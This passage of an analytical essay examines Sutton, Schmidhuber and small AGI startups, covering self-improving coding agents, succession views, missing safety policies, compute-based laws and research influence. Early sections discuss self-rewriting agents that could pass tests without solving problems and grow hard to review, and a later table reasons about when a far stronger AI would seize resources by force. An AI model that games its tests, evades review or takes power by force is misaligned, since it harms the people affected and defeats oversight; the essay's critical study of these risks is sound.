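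The time saving is impressive. The accuracy lead is less so, since 34 of 60 problems solved instead of 32 could easily be luck. The family score seems to be a better guide than an agent's own score, because it correlated much more strongly with how well the agent's best descendant did.

In a larger experiment, the machine raised an agent's score on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave the improved agent a stronger language model, and it solved 57.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. The best officially checked agent designed by people, which used a different model, solved 56.7 per cent. They call this result "human-level", meaning that the machine designed an agent about as well as human engineers had, but they didn't compare the agent with human programmers.

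Better language models have since scored much higher. A table in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 78.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with a very simple set of tools. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can't improve the language model itself, because it edits only the code and instructions around the model. Its designers would like to extend it to the model's weights. Other researchers have taken up the idea of self-improving agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) compares a new method with the Darwin and Huxley machines, and *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) cites a Mendel Gödel Machine from August 2026.

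Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can rewrite itself "carries inherent risk" because it may change in unexpected ways. Their main precaution was to run everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents from affecting other systems. This is sensible for experiments, but it wouldn't protect someone who used the finished agent outside the sandbox.

The machine also chose agents only by the number of tests they passed. A Gödel machine would at least prove that a change served its written goal, whereas here a change only had to do well on a sample of problems. If an agent found a way to pass tests without solving the problems, the machine would favour that agent's family. People could look for such tricks by reading the changes, but that was already getting difficult. Some agents stored records of their edits inside records of earlier edits, which Wang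 and colleagues called "mind-bending". Another agent had begun to make several rewrites whenever it was told to make one.

### What the founder's views predicted

NNAISENSE spent most of its time helping manufacturers waste less material, though Schmidhuber's talks alone might have suggested a reckless company racing to build humanity's replacement. He was its chief scientist, not its chief executive, and customers like TRUMPF had their own reasons for wanting the software to work. A glass maker, for example, needs its tanks to stay at the right temperature, whatever it thinks of Schmidhuber's views on the future.

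Schmidhuber's views may even have helped with sales, since an ambitious goal can attract customers and talented staff even when a company is nowhere near achieving it. His speaker biography for an online industry event on BigMarker described his lifelong goal of building an AI smarter than himself. It introduced him alongside a colleague whose job was to sell NNAISENSE's engineering services.

But the company's record isn't good evidence that it would have been careful with a real AGI. It apparently never had one, and it tried to sell ARC as an AGI as soon as it thought it could. A small firm that sorts metal parts because it can't yet build a general AI will look harmless whatever its founders believe. Its customers' engineers could also reject software that didn't work, while a more general agent might affect many people who couldn't reject it.

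Schmidhuber's beliefs were a fair guide to what the company hoped to build, but not to how much care it took. The most worrying thing it is known to have offered was a control system that could change tasks without offline verification. Any company might have offered the same to save its customers money, even one whose founder was terrified of AI. Schmidhuber said in 2023 that he had no concerns about the acceleration of AI, but he later co-authored the Huxley-Gödel paper, which warns about inherent risk and uses a sandbox.

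## Regulation, openness and the companies' own safety measures

Sutton and Schmidhuber both oppose most of the rules that campaigners want governments to impose on AI. If governments agreed with the two men, safety would depend largely on rules that companies set for themselves. Keen, Oak Lab and NNAISENSE seem to have published hardly any such rules, and lawmakers designed the existing AI laws for much larger projects.

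### Cooperation without a central authority

In lectures in Edmonton in May 2025 and Singapore in June, Sutton compared two ways for agents with different goals to live together. One is centralised control, in which an authority decides what everyone may do. The other is decentralised cooperation, which BetaKit summarised as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. For example, a baker saving for a boat can pay a plumber saving for a wedding to fix his pipes, even if they don't share a goal or like each other.

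Sutton told the Singapore audience that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world", according to NUS News. He thinks central authorities tend to take too much power and abuse it, or slow everybody down with "sclerotic friction". He also thinks calls for control come from fear, which could divide parties who would otherwise get along.

He applies this to machines as well as people. In Edmonton he called the arguments for controlling AI "eerily similar" to those for controlling people. He compared restrictions on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions with letters calling for a pause in AI, limits on its computing power, attempts to align it with people's goals, and "safety" in general.

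His worry about authorities is sensible, and many people who fear AI share it. A would-be dictator would be tempted to capture a body that could decide who may run a superintelligent AI.

But his list mixes very different things. The best-known pause letter, from March 2023, called for central control. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Alignment doesn't need a central authority, since a company can try to make its own product do what it intends. Sutton can't avoid alignment either, because somebody has to choose the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. Oak Lab will have to decide what its agents pursue, or let its customers decide.

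It is also possible to be afraid of something for good reasons. BetaKit reported that Sutton had put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Someone who accepted those odds and thought AGI might be dangerous could want rules soon without being in a panic. Sutton disagrees about the danger. After winning the Turing Award, he told BetaKit that the "doomers" were "out of line" and their concerns overblown, and that he feared AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. (He does have a more ordinary worry, which is that people will believe whatever a language model tells them.)

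### When one side can gain by force

Sutton admitted in Edmonton that people often "suck" at cooperating. In Singapore he explained that people won't cooperate if they were brought up where it isn't rational to, so he wants AIs to live in a world where cooperation is the natural thing to do. His case therefore depends on whether cooperating would benefit an AI much stronger than humans.

Suppose a strong party gains $g$ a year by trading with a weaker one. It could instead seize everything the weaker party owns, which would be worth $v$ a year to it, at a yearly cost of $c$ for fighting and its consequences. It does better by trading only if

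$$g > v - c.$$

With some invented figures:

| Situation | Gain from trade ($g$) | Value of what it could seize ($v$) | Cost of force ($c$) | Gain from force ($v - c$) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries with similar armies | 4 | 5 | 8 | −3 | Trade |
| An AI much stronger than people | 1 | 15 | 2 | 13 | Force |
| The same AI, if others would punish it | 1 | 15 | 17 | −2 | Trade |

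Countries gain little from conquering similar countries because wars are expensive and conquered people rebel. A powerful AI might win easily, and it could make better use of our land and power stations than we do. Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, as when a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. So $g$ would probably stay above zero, but peace requires it to be larger than $v - c$.

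Something like the second row happened in 1835 on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori, who lived there, had given up war centuries earlier. When about 900 Māori arrived from the mainland with guns, the Moriori held a council and decided to keep the peace and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. They could have accepted the offer, but took the islands by force because nobody there could stop them.

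Sutton's best reply would be that, if there were many AIs, those that benefited from peace could punish any that broke it, without a world government. Countries sometimes manage this, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. But the other AIs would have to be stronger than the attacker, notice the attack in time, and prefer protecting people to taking a share of the loot. Since Sutton expects one design to produce many minds, the AIs might have more in common with one another than with us.

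The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have suggested letting AIs own property, make contracts and go to court. This would raise the gain from trade, so an AI would have more to lose by going to war with people. The proposal is close to what Sutton wants, and it could work well while AIs are weak enough to need the courts. But courts are a central authority backed by police. Most countries use such an authority to keep the strong from robbing the weak, and they limit its power by law to prevent abuse.

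In Singapore, Sutton advised changing the world AIs operate in rather than the AIs themselves. Someone has to deter the use of force in that world, and he hasn't explained who would do it if people followed his advice to resist centralised control.

### Open research and open source

Sutton has acted on his belief in openness. The non-profit he set up in 2023, now called the Openmind Research Institute, makes all its research freely available, and he told the Singapore audience that "no country can dominate and control this research output". He hoped to put its headquarters in Singapore. He said that Singapore, unlike some countries, doesn't make institutes sign agreements to keep their work from certain other countries.

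Oak Lab is a company, but it too has started by publishing. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes its first research post, on an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. The algorithm adapts Sutton's old method of adjusting step sizes for use in neural networks, so that they learn from predictive signals and ignore noise. Publishing the method lets other researchers find its flaws, but nobody could take a published algorithm back if it turned out to be dangerous.

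Openness wouldn't necessarily prevent domination, either, because a free algorithm is of limited use to a country that lacks the chips to run it. Sutton hopes for an agent that runs on very little power. Such an agent would help these countries, but it would also be available to people who shouldn't have it.

Schmidhuber also supports open source. In April 2023 he and other researchers backed an open letter to the European Parliament from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for training AI. The letter warned that strict rules for every developer would drive out open-source research and leave the field to a few large companies. This is a reasonable point about the burden of paperwork, and one can accept it and still want strict rules for the most dangerous systems.

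The next month he told the *Guardian* that nobody could stop AI, because countries have different goals and some wouldn't join a moratorium. He added that people shouldn't stop it anyway, because most of the research is meant to help them. He said that the tools bad actors use can also be used against them, and that he was much more worried about nuclear bombs.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for him. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different goals, but they agreed to limit their missiles, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from roughly 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Rivals can agree if each fears the weapons more than it hopes to gain from them and can check what the other is doing. Such checks might be much harder with AI, which would be a better argument against a pause than countries' disagreements.

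His point about using the same tools for defence holds better for some threats than for others. A bank and a thief can both use AI to search the bank's software for security flaws, and the bank can start first. But if someone used AI to make a new virus, defenders with the same tools would still be at a disadvantage, because they would have to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people while the virus spread.

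Carmack has said much less. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described an AI that could be a "universal remote worker". EMARKETER's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI*, citing Salon, reports that he also said he kept out of debates on the ethics of AI and avoided "even really thinking about it". He may have thought about it since. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) reports that he now considers AGI the most important problem of the future, and it would be odd to hold that view without wondering what AGI might do to people.

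### What Keen, Oak Lab and NNAISENSE have published

No safety policies, named safety staff, outside evaluations or public safety commitments were found at any of the three companies. They may take precautions in private. Five people can agree on a rule without writing it down, but then nobody outside can check the rule or complain if they break it.

In September 2023, Keen and Sutton announced a partnership to work towards "establishing, advancing and documenting AGI signs of life", in the words of Amii's press release. The release doesn't mention safety or include a plan for what Keen would do after documenting those signs, though it would have been a natural place for one.

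Oak Lab is only three months old. Sutton and Javed didn't discuss AI safety in their interview with Sequoia Capital. When they said they wanted to be "super aligned", they meant that the people they hire should all work toward the same goal. Neither BetaKit's report on the launch nor The Next Web's mentions any safety measures.

NNAISENSE is a different case because its systems worked in factories, where a fault could injure someone. Its researchers called for safeguards, and its customers' engineers could catch some mistakes, but neither is a policy for general AI.

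A company as small as Oak Lab could list on one page the abilities that would make the team stop and call in outsiders, such as an agent's copying itself to another computer without permission. It could also specify who may switch an agent off and how often the team retests an agent whose weights keep changing. None of this would require a government, so Sutton's objection to central control doesn't apply.

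### Three startups with different founders

Three other research companies, whose founders aren't known to favour succession, are much richer than Oak Lab but resemble it in important ways.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised on its website to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", as quoted by AleksandarK in *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches a New Venture*. This commitment is much clearer than anything from Keen or Oak Lab, but it would be hard to check. Engineers can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but to say that safety is "ahead" they would need a way to compare safety with ability, and the company doesn't seem to have published one.

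Gross had also helped lead Keen's first funding round, two years before he helped start Safe Superintelligence. He was evidently willing to invest in an AGI company without a published safety policy.

Ineffable Intelligence is the closest comparison to Oak Lab. David Silver, Sutton's former student and co-author, runs it from London. Its investors include Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital. Their *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the company's mission as making "first contact with superintelligence". Silver plans a "superlearner" that starts without human data and discovers everything through its own experience. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that he was raising about a billion dollars. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported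 that the company was worth $5 billion and had added six "cofounders" by September 2026.

Huang and Lin don't mention safety, though an investor's announcement is a poor place to look for it. Silver and Sutton had written that agents acting on their own for long periods need more safety research. But the superlearner would be close to the kind of agent Byrnes worries about most, because it wouldn't learn any decency from human writing before it started pursuing rewards.

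Silver's approach has one likely safety advantage over Sutton's. Huang and Lin say the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. An agent can crash a simulated lorry repeatedly without hurting anyone, and its designers can look for bad habits before they let it drive a real one. Sutton thinks simulations are far too small to produce a real mind, and if he's right, his agents will have to make more of their mistakes among people.

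Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun distrusts language models as much as Sutton does, and has ridiculed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Yet AMI says on its website that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

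The site doesn't explain the guardrails in detail, but the usual way to plan under such limits is fairly simple. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the result of each possible plan, throws out every plan that would break a rule, and picks the best of those that remain. If $f(a)$ is the predicted result of plan $a$, the agent solves

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(f(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{harm}(f(a)) \le \text{limit}.$$

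Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine and must stay at least a metre from patients.

| Plan | Time | Predicted distance from nearest patient | Score with a 1-minute penalty for getting too close | Allowed by the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 2 minutes | 0.3 metres | 3 | No |
| Along the corridor | 4 minutes | 1.5 metres | 4 | Yes |

A robot that only adds up penalties goes through the ward, because the total is 3 for that route and 4 for the corridor. To prevent this, its designers would have to guess how large to make the penalty. With a guardrail, the robot takes the corridor however much time it could save by going through the ward. A single reward has trouble expressing this kind of rule.

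However, a guardrail can fail when the prediction it relies on is wrong. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a patient in the corridor will stand still, the robot may plan a route that breaks the rule. A guardrail against deception is also harder to specify than a distance of one metre, because nobody has found a comparably exact definition of deceiving someone.

| Company | Size or money | Public position on safety | Detailed safety policy |
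|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | Six researchers in 2025 | Carmack said he avoided discussing AI ethics | None found |
| Oak Lab | A few people, no announced funding | None found | None found |
| NNAISENSE | 25 employees in 2018 | Its researchers called for safeguards | None found |
| Safe Superintelligence | More than $1 billion raised | Safety should stay ahead of capabilities | None found |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Valued at $5 billion | Silver has called for more safety research | None found |
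| AMI | $1.03 billion raised | Promises controllable systems with guardrails | None found |

### Why there are so few safety measures

The founders' attitudes could explain Oak Lab's silence, but not the last column of the table, which is the same for founders who aren't known to want AI to take over. Sutton thinks succession would be fine and that many calls for safety are really calls for control, so he has little reason to write a safety policy.

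Small size is probably a better explanation. The large AI companies have policies because their models can already do things that worry people, and because they have staff to test them. Keen's robot needed hours of practice to get better at *Pong*, so testing whether it could help someone build a weapon would have been pointless. But Safe Superintelligence made its promise when it was little more than its three founders, so even a small company can say something about safety.

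Keen described its work as research, and Ineffable doesn't appear to sell anything either. A company without a product has no customers asking whether its AI is reliable, and no users whom the AI could harm. This is a good excuse for not testing a product, but accidents can still happen in the laboratory, where an agent that learns all the time may be at its least predictable.

Distrust of language models could affect a company's safety measures in two ways. Many standard safety tests use written questions about subjects such as viruses and computer hacking, which a robot that plays Atari can't answer. Researchers who think the rest of the field is on the wrong track may also believe they have plenty of time. But AMI and Safe Superintelligence have both made promises about safety, even though AMI is just as sceptical about language models and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver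 departs to found AI startup* says that Safe Superintelligence is looking for approaches beyond them.

Six companies are too few to separate these explanations properly. The companies' small size and early stage probably explain most of the missing policies, while the founders' attitudes may have more influence on whether a company talks about safety at all. Despite its promise, AMI may end up doing no more about safety than Oak Lab, which has said nothing about it.

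The founders' attitudes would matter much more if Oak Lab built an agent that could do serious harm. Somebody would then have to argue for stopping, perhaps against a founder who had wanted to see this for 50 years. Oak Lab wants to hire only people who come to share its founders' view of the field. That view is about how minds learn, not about succession, but a small team that agrees about nearly everything is less likely to include someone who will object.

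### Which laws apply

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The company that puts such a model on the market must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Several American states have passed or considered similar laws, and California's and New York's set a higher threshold.

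| Law | Operations used in training | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ | None |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million a year |

In California, a developer that meets only the computing test must still publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and publish a full safety framework. Oak Lab has no known revenue, so it could meet the computing test without having to write one.

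These laws can apply to foreign companies that offer their models locally, so moving to Toronto wouldn't protect Oak Lab from them. But the EU's law exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company that only does research could therefore build a very capable agent without most of the law's duties applying to it.

Canada has no equivalent law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, and nothing comparable appears to have replaced it. Oak Lab still has to obey ordinary Canadian law, including privacy and negligence rules, but those mostly help people after something has gone wrong.

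Keen is in Dallas, according to The Indian Express. Texas has had an AI law since January 2026, but it mainly forbids certain uses, such as building AI intended to get people to harm themselves. It doesn't require companies to test whether they could control an AGI. NNAISENSE is in Switzerland, outside the EU, although its German owner has to follow EU law.

### A learner that uses as much power as a kettle

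Sutton's route to the 20-watt target starts from an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today. Such an agent would stay below the legal thresholds for a very long time.

A leading AI chip of recent years uses about 700 watts and performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. There are about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds in a year, so a 2,000-watt learner would perform

$$\frac{2{,}000}{700} \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 9 \times 10^{22}$$

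operations a year. Dividing $10^{25}$ by this gives about 110 years. If it had started learning during the First World War, it would only recently have reached the EU's threshold. California's would take about 1,100 years.

The calculation assumes that all the power goes to the chips, that they always run at full speed, that every operation counts as training, and that nobody ever replaces them. Real chips often manage well under half their full speed, which would make the wait longer. Better chips would make it much shorter. If the owner kept upgrading, and efficiency doubled every 18 months as Sutton assumes, the learner would perform

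$$9 \times 10^{22} \times \frac{1.5}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/1.5} - 1\right)$$

operations in its first $T$ years.

| Assumption | Time to reach $10^{25}$ | Time to reach $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips, full speed | 110 years | 1,100 years |
| Same chips, 40 per cent of full speed | 280 years | 2,800 years |
| Constant upgrades, full speed | 8.6 years | 13.5 years |

Sutton's own assumption about hardware cuts the wait from more than a century to less than nine years. But this holds only if the agent keeps all its knowledge when it moves to new chips, and even nine years is a long time for a capable agent to operate without the extra rules.

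Copies make it harder to count a model's total computation. About 110 learners would together perform $10^{25}$ operations in a year. A regulator could reasonably count them as one model if they regularly combined what they learned in a single set of weights, but if each customer had a separate copy that learned different things, the copies would probably count separately, even if there were 100,000 of them.

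Continual learning also makes it less clear when to do the counting. The makers of a frozen model know how many operations its training took before they release it. An Oak Lab agent would go on training in the customer's home, so its total would keep rising after the sale. EU guidelines from 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the change if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Oak Lab trained an agent for three years on 2,000 watts, a customer who let it learn for just over another year on the same machine might end up with some of a developer's legal duties. (The guidelines treat models as general-purpose mainly if they can produce language, images or video, so this wouldn't affect someone with a robot that plays *Pong*.)

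Silver's company, Ineffable, could reach the EU threshold far sooner. A thousand of the same chips would take only about 116 days at full speed, and *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable will use newer Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Two former colleagues with similar ideas about intelligence could face quite different rules because one uses much more computing power.

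Lawmakers chose computing power because it is easy to measure and because language models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Oak Lab is betting that a better algorithm could do as much with far less. If the bet succeeds, a very capable agent will fall below the threshold. Its agents will also fall below it if the bet fails, but that won't matter much because they'll be too weak to be dangerous.

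The European Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, using other evidence such as its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. These criteria would suit an Oak Lab agent much better than the threshold does. But the Commission would first have to know about the agent, which it could easily miss because the machine draws only as much power as a kettle.

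## How much influence these researchers and companies have

Sutton's Oak Lab is very small, but a researcher can affect AI without running a large company. Other people may use his methods, his students may build important systems, and he may persuade politicians or the public. Sutton and Schmidhuber have had far more influence through their methods and students than through their companies. It is much harder to tell how many people they have persuaded to welcome succession, because nobody seems to have counted.

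### Staff and money

When Sutton joined Carmack at Keen in 2023, he said it was "truly audacious" to think that the company could contribute, because other companies had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions of dollars, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*. Carmack called himself an unashamed capitalist and said the work could make him a trillionaire if everything went well.

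The big companies' spending has since grown much larger. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Keen's $20 million in less than 15 minutes.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the money also pays for Amazon's warehouses and for many data centres that serve customers, not researchers. But even if only 1 per cent of it went into AI research, that would be $7.25 billion, more than 360 times what Keen announced.

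Oak Lab has announced no funding, and its founders plan to grow to perhaps 15 people. A rival with 3,000 technical staff would be 200 times that size. Schmidhuber no longer has his own company aiming at general AI, and he only advises Sakana. Unless something unexpected happens, neither Sutton nor Schmidhuber is likely to help build one of the leading systems in the next few years.

### What a cheap algorithm would change

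Small teams have surprised the field before. In 2012 two graduate students and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won a major image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years nearly everyone working on computer vision had switched to neural networks. Google bought the three researchers' company a few months after the contest.

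Oak Lab might have a success like that, but it would need an extraordinary algorithm to overtake the large companies by efficiency alone. Suppose Oak Lab runs its learner on 2,000 watts, and a rival runs a data centre on a gigawatt (a billion watts) with equally good chips. To get as much out of its computer as the rival does, Oak Lab's algorithm would have to be more efficient by a factor of

$$\frac{10^9}{2{,}000} = 500{,}000.$$

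If the rival then copied the algorithm, it would be 500,000 times ahead again.

More computing power doesn't always help, though. A phone can run a chess program that beats the world champion, and someone who only wanted to beat him would gain nothing from a bigger computer. If Oak Lab could make an agent that learned a new job as well as a person does, many customers might not care that a gigawatt could produce a better one. Sutton also believes today's methods will reach a limit that more power can't overcome. If he's right, a small laboratory could do something the large ones couldn't do however much they spent, at least until they copied it.

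Other research groups might not take long to copy Oak Lab's algorithm. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he doesn't see any groups that believe such efficiency is possible, which gives Oak Lab a head start, but a working demonstration would change their minds. They would have to train a new model from scratch to use the algorithm, but they regularly train new models anyway. Oak Lab has also begun by publishing its work, which makes it easier to copy.

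A large company might even find the algorithm without Oak Lab's help. According to Kahn, Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. If this works well, a company with plenty of computers could search through millions of learning rules in the time Sutton and Javed take to consider a few, which would support Sutton's own bitter lesson.

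The best sign that Oak Lab deserves more attention would be an outside group using its methods to keep a large model learning for months without forgetting what it knew. Such a result would probably make Sutton much more influential, whether or not his company became important.

### Sutton's methods in today's language models

Sutton already has this sort of influence. The Indian Express calls reinforcement learning vital to training the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and two of the ideas he helped develop are especially important.

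The value function in the Alberta Plan learns from changes in its own estimates through temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988. For a language model working on a maths problem, the value function might estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after one line of working, that line deserves credit, even though the model hasn't finished.

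Policy gradients change the agent's behaviour directly. The agent tries something, compares the reward with what it would normally expect, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever did better. In the simplest version, the weights $\theta$ change in proportion to

$$(\text{reward} - \text{baseline}) \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\text{answer})$ is the probability that the model gives this answer, and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The baseline is the reward the model would normally get.

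Suppose the model answers the same problem four times and gets it right once. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the average is 0.25. The right answer scored 0.75 above average, so training makes it more likely. Each wrong answer scored 0.25 below average, so training makes it less likely.

OpenAI combined the two ideas when it trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. It used PPO, the method that Dohare and colleagues later tested on their simulated ant. PPO is a policy-gradient method that normally relies on a value function for its baseline. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a simpler method called GRPO, which drops the value function and compares each answer with the average of a group, roughly as in the example above. DeepSeek used it to train R1, its well-known reasoning model. So policy gradients have become more important to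 language models, while temporal-difference learning may have become less so. (The leading American companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone outside to be sure.)

Sutton doesn't deserve all the credit for temporal-difference learning and the "actor-critic (policy gradient)" algorithms, which Amii lists among his contributions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used something like temporal-difference learning in the 1950s, and Ronald Williams published the basic policy-gradient rule in 1992. Sutton and three colleagues later proved a theorem that showed how to combine that rule with a learned value function. If Sutton had stayed in psychology, somebody else would probably have worked out most of this, though perhaps years later.

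OpenAI used these methods to train InstructGPT to follow people's instructions and say fewer harmful things. Sutton dislikes attempts to align AI with people's goals, yet his work has provided some of the main tools for doing so. His algorithms work whatever the reward is for, so a company can use them without sharing his opinions, and he can't prevent it.

### "The Bitter Lesson" as a slogan

Sutton's most widely read work may be "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay with no mathematics. The investor Sonya Huang told Sutton that she considered it "the bible of the field", though she was also flattering a guest. She added that the title may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings, where people ask whether a plan is "bitter lesson pilled". Her opinion of the essay matters more than most readers' because she decides where to invest a great deal of money.

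It is hard to say how much "The Bitter Lesson" changed what anyone did. Sutton said he wrote it after watching the field for decades, and that he had given a talk on the same theme a year earlier. By the time it came out, OpenAI had already announced GPT-2, a language model about ten times larger than its predecessor. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that language models improved predictably as they got larger, which gave companies a much better reason to spend billions than an essay could. The essay probably helped people explain and defend a decision they had other reasons to make.

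Sutton also can't control what people do with the phrase. According to Huang, the large laboratories are working hard on synthetic data, which Sutton rejects. Sutton has had to summarize the essay in a 26-word post on X, partly to make clear that he wasn't telling people to stop inventing clever algorithms. If his readers can misunderstand a short essay about computing power, we shouldn't assume that they have also absorbed his views on succession.

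### LSTM and the argument over credit

Schmidhuber's influence on commercial products came earlier. The LSTM addressed a problem with older networks that read a sentence one word at a time, which was that they tended to lose what they had read at the beginning. In its usual form, the network keeps a memory $c$ and updates it at each step $t$ by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new information, $i_t$ is how much of it to let in, and $f_t$ is how much of the old memory to keep. The network learns to set $f_t$ and $i_t$ for itself. (In the 1997 version the old memory was always kept in full; Schmidhuber and two colleagues added the adjustable $f_t$ later.)

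To choose "are" over "is" in "The keys that I left on the table in the kitchen are gone," a network has to retain the information that "keys" was plural. If an older network keeps 80 per cent of a memory at each word, it has $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, left after ten words, while an LSTM that has learned to keep 99 per cent still has about 90 per cent. The signal used to correct the network's mistakes during training fades in much the same way, so an LSTM also learns more easily from a mistake that began many words earlier.

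Google started using LSTMs for voice search on Android phones in 2015 and for Google Translate in 2016. According to Schmidhuber's KAUST biography, Apple also used them for Siri, Amazon for Alexa, and Facebook for more than 4 billion translations a day, and his laboratory's networks were on 3 billion devices by the middle of the decade. These figures come from his own side, but few people in the field would dispute that LSTMs were widely used at the time.

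Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order, so transformers make much better use of modern chips. Nearly all well-known language models now use transformers, so Schmidhuber's direct influence on products has shrunk.

Schmidhuber claims some of the credit for later advances in AI. His biography describes a design of his from 1991 as equivalent to a simplified kind of transformer, and GANs, a famous method of generating images, as a case of something he introduced in 1990. It also presents ResNet, a very widely used image network, as a version of his team's Highway Net. Others in the field dispute how much credit he should get for these.

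However, the dispute matters less for judging Schmidhuber's influence than it seems to. If he had the idea behind the transformer in 1991 and the Google team reached it independently, he deserves credit for being first, but the transformer would exist without him. The biography also says that DanNet, his team's network, won computer vision contests in 2011, a year before AlexNet. That seems correct, and DanNet deserves to be better known, but it was AlexNet that changed most researchers' minds. A fair estimate of his influence should rest mainly on the LSTM and the researchers who trained at his institute, both of which are impressive without the disputed claims.

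### Students and colleagues

Sutton has supervised almost 60 early-career researchers, according to Amii. The most famous, David Silver, studied computer Go for his doctorate at the University of Alberta. He later led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo began by imitating human players, then used a policy gradient to improve through games against itself.

Silver left DeepMind around the start of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in January. In April his company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by the company's law firm, Cooley. The round was 55 times the size of Keen's first and the largest seed financing Europe had seen. Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the investors.

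Silver is a former student of Sutton's, and his plan for a "superlearner" could easily have come from Sutton. Sutton's ideas about learning now have far more funding at Silver's company than at Sutton's own, but the investors were paying for Silver's record. Kahn reports that the venture capital firm Flying Fish approached Silver in early 2024, in case he ever left DeepMind, and eventually made the first investment in his company.

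Schmidhuber's institute, IDSIA, supplied DeepMind with people too. Shane Legg took his doctorate there under Marcus Hutter, then founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, who also trained at IDSIA, joined early. Wierstra, Graves and Silver were three of the seven people who wrote DeepMind's 2013 paper on Atari games, which did a lot to make the company well known.

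AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top level of the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, also combined the two traditions. It had an LSTM at its core and learned partly through policy gradients and temporal-difference learning. Three of Silver's new cofounders, including Oh, worked on it with him.

### Whether the opinions travel with the methods

The available cases suggest that students often don't adopt their teachers' views on succession, which weakens the case for worrying about who taught whom.

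Silver and Sutton wrote that agents acting on their own need more safety research, and Silver has talked about giving an AI the goal of supporting human well-being. He doesn't seem to have argued that AI should take humanity's place. Andrew Barto, who taught Sutton and worked with him for decades, used the attention from their Turing Award to criticise AI companies. He told the *Financial Times* in March 2025 that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it.

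Legg spent years at the institute where Schmidhuber worked and left with the ambition to build general AI, but he was not reassured about its risks. In 2011 he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century. Kruel put similar questions to Schmidhuber, who thought that attempts to make every AI friendly were doomed.

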